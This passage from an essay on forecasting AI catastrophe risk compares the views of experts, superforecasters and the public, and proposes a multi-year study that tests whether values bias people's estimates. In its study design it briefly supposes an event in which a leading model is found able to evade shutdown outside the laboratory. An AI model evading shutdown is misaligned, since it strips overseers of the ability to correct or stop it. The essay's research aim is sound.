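"Rapid" here means that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Even on that assumption, the experts of 2026 were no more worried than the experts of 2022, although AI had beaten nearly everyone's expectations in the four years between. Reassuring evidence about control may have offset the surprises about ability. But the two groups were made up of different people, and many of the 2022 experts had chosen to specialise in existential risk, so the table can't show that anybody's estimate fell.

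The panel's superforecasters gave a median 70% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. They probably wouldn't have given the highest figure of the three groups if they had an emotional or ideological need to think AI harmless.

Panellists were estimating when a major government would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. Those who expected this soon took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from general release as a sign that dangerous abilities had arrived. Those who expected it later responded to the same news by arguing that voluntary restraint by companies makes government action less necessary. Both readings are sensible, and they are compatible. But people can nearly always find a sensible reading that fits their expectations once they have seen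 the news, so explanations given afterwards are poor evidence of how they reason.

The best evidence would come from asking the same people the same question repeatedly. The panel has begun to do this. Members who forecast in the summer of 2025 how AI would affect society by 2040 answered that question again in 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

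### Can each side pass for the other?

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test, which checks whether people can argue for a view they reject well enough to pass as believers. In a version for AI risk, sceptics and concerned people would both write essays arguing that AI threatens human survival, and concerned judges would try to pick out the sceptics. The sceptics would pass if the judges did no better than chance. Concerned people would take the same test in reverse, writing sceptical essays for sceptical judges. A judge who classified at least 15 of 20 essays correctly would probably not be guessing, since guessing does that well only about 2% of the time.

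People who have weighed the other side's arguments and rejected them should be able to reproduce them, while people who dismissed those arguments because they disliked the conclusion or the people who believed it are more likely to write a caricature.

The participants in the adversarial collaboration came close to passing, since each group's list of the other side's arguments resembled that side's own. But nobody had to guess who had written what, and the participants had just spent weeks discussing the subject with their opponents. People who have never done that may do much worse. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one of Field's experts named the idea that AGI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in the films. Yudkowsky would not accept that as a summary of his view, because nothing in his argument requires consciousness. (Some of the papers that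 Bareis and colleagues reviewed might fit it, so it matters which concerned people do the judging.)

The 2022 tournament included a similar test, using numerical forecasts. For questions about the distant future, participants earned points by predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters predicted the experts' answers about as well as the experts themselves did, but that the experts were worse at predicting the superforecasters' answers. So the experts seem to have understood the superforecasters less well than the superforecasters understood them. The participants who best predicted others' answers also gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the five AI experts in the top fifth, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts.

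Five experts are too few to show that people worry less about AI the better they understand everyone's views. Superforecasters also had an advantage in predicting each other that had nothing to do with AI, because they are a fairly small community whose members had often discussed forecasts with one another. Predicting someone's number is also much easier than explaining how she reached it.

A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because someone can state the opposing case accurately and still reject it for reasons unrelated to the evidence, as a barrister does for a client. Some people also fail because they write badly or have never read the arguments, not because of ideology. To reduce these problems, researchers could give everyone the same reading beforehand and compare each person's essay with one they write on an unrelated controversy. They would also need to supervise the writing,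 since anyone with access to a language model could submit a convincing essay about a view they had never tried to understand.

### A design for a decisive study

Each test has a weakness that another could make up for. An experiment that varies the proposed remedy can show whether values cause people's estimates of AI risk, which surveys can't do. People can explain away a surprise after it happens, unless they have said in advance how it would affect their estimate. A single study that followed the same people for about three years could combine these methods.

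The researchers would recruit AI safety researchers, superforecasters, AI company staff and a large group of educated people with no connection to the field. Several weeks before anyone mentioned risk, all participants would answer questions about their values and interests, such as how many lives now they would give up to save a million lives in a thousand years, whether it would be bad if happy machines replaced us, and whether they own shares in AI companies or earn a salary from preventing AI catastrophe. A separate quiz would measure what they know about AI and about the arguments on both sides.

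Participants would estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100. This definition doesn't require a view about humanity's lost potential. They would then choose from a list of events that could happen within three years, such as a testing organisation finding that a leading model can evade shutdown outside the laboratory. For each event they chose, they would say how likely it is and what their estimate of the chance of catastrophe would be if it happened and if it didn't.

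Forecasting questions need exact wording, set beforehand, so that both sides can't claim the same event as support. On 12 June 2026, just after the panel had given its forecasts about government restrictions, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute ruled that this didn't count, because the panel's question was about restrictions on a first release and these models had already been released.

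**Remedies vary at random.** Before estimating the risk, a third of the participants would read that experts were considering a permanent international ban on more powerful AI, a third would read about a plan to build defensive AI as fast as possible, and the rest would read about no remedy. Everyone would estimate the risk *if governments took no new action*, because an effective remedy would be a legitimate reason to give a lower estimate. The researchers would need about 385 people in each third to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point difference in the share whose estimates exceed some threshold (for example, a share of 50% against 40%). There may not be enough superforecasters or safety researchers for that, so this part would depend mainly on the larger group.

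**Updates receive a score.** When an event resolved, participants would estimate the risk again. The score would compare how far they moved with how far they had said they would:

share of the promised update = log(new odds ÷ old odds) / log(promised odds ÷ old odds)

Suppose a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% said that a finding about shutdown would raise her estimate to 1%, but she raises it only to 0.2%. Measured in log odds, she has made 30% of the update she promised. If a concerned participant at 20% said that three quiet years would lower his estimate to 15%, and he lowers it only to 19%, he has made 18% of his.

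A participant could attribute any difference to other events in those years. To isolate the effect of one result, a testing organisation could show it to a randomly chosen half of the participants a week before publication. If the two halves then gave different estimates, the result would almost certainly be the reason.

A dogmatist could still get a perfect score by saying in advance that their estimate won't change and then not changing it. So the researchers should also ask participants for the main reason behind each estimate, and what the estimate would be if that reason no longer held. If a sceptic says the risk is low because robots will stay clumsy, but would keep her estimate at 0.1% even if robots became skilful, then clumsy robots were not really why she thought the risk was low. The same goes for a concerned participant who says he is worried because nobody knows how to align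 AI, but would keep his estimate at 20% even if somebody worked it out.

This study would benefit from an outside standard for how far each event should move a reasonable person. AI forecasters might provide one, since Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But conditional forecasts, which would make up most of this study, come first on his list of things AI forecasters have yet to show they can do. Another problem is that the companies that train the underlying models have an interest in the answer.

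The results that would embarrass each camp are fairly easy to state in advance:

| Part of the study | Counts against the concerned | Counts against the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Among people with equal knowledge, those who hope for posthumanity or weigh future lives heavily give higher estimates | Among people with equal knowledge, those who own AI shares or hope most for AI's benefits give lower estimates |
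| Remedy | Their estimates fall when the remedy is a ban that would end their hopes for AI, or a plan that gives AI companies more power | Their estimates fall when the remedy is a ban, but not when it is defensive AI |
| Updates | They move as promised after alarming results but not after reassuring ones | They move as promised after reassuring results but not after alarming ones |

The result on updates would be the most damaging, because participants would be failing to meet their own standard. A correlation with values would be the least damaging, since a third factor could always explain it.

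The size of any effect would matter as much as its direction. If mentioning a ban halved the sceptics' median estimate, that would be a clear case of solution aversion. But the two groups' estimates in the adversarial collaboration differed by a factor of more than 160, so doubling the sceptics' estimate to correct for the bias would still leave a factor of more than 80.
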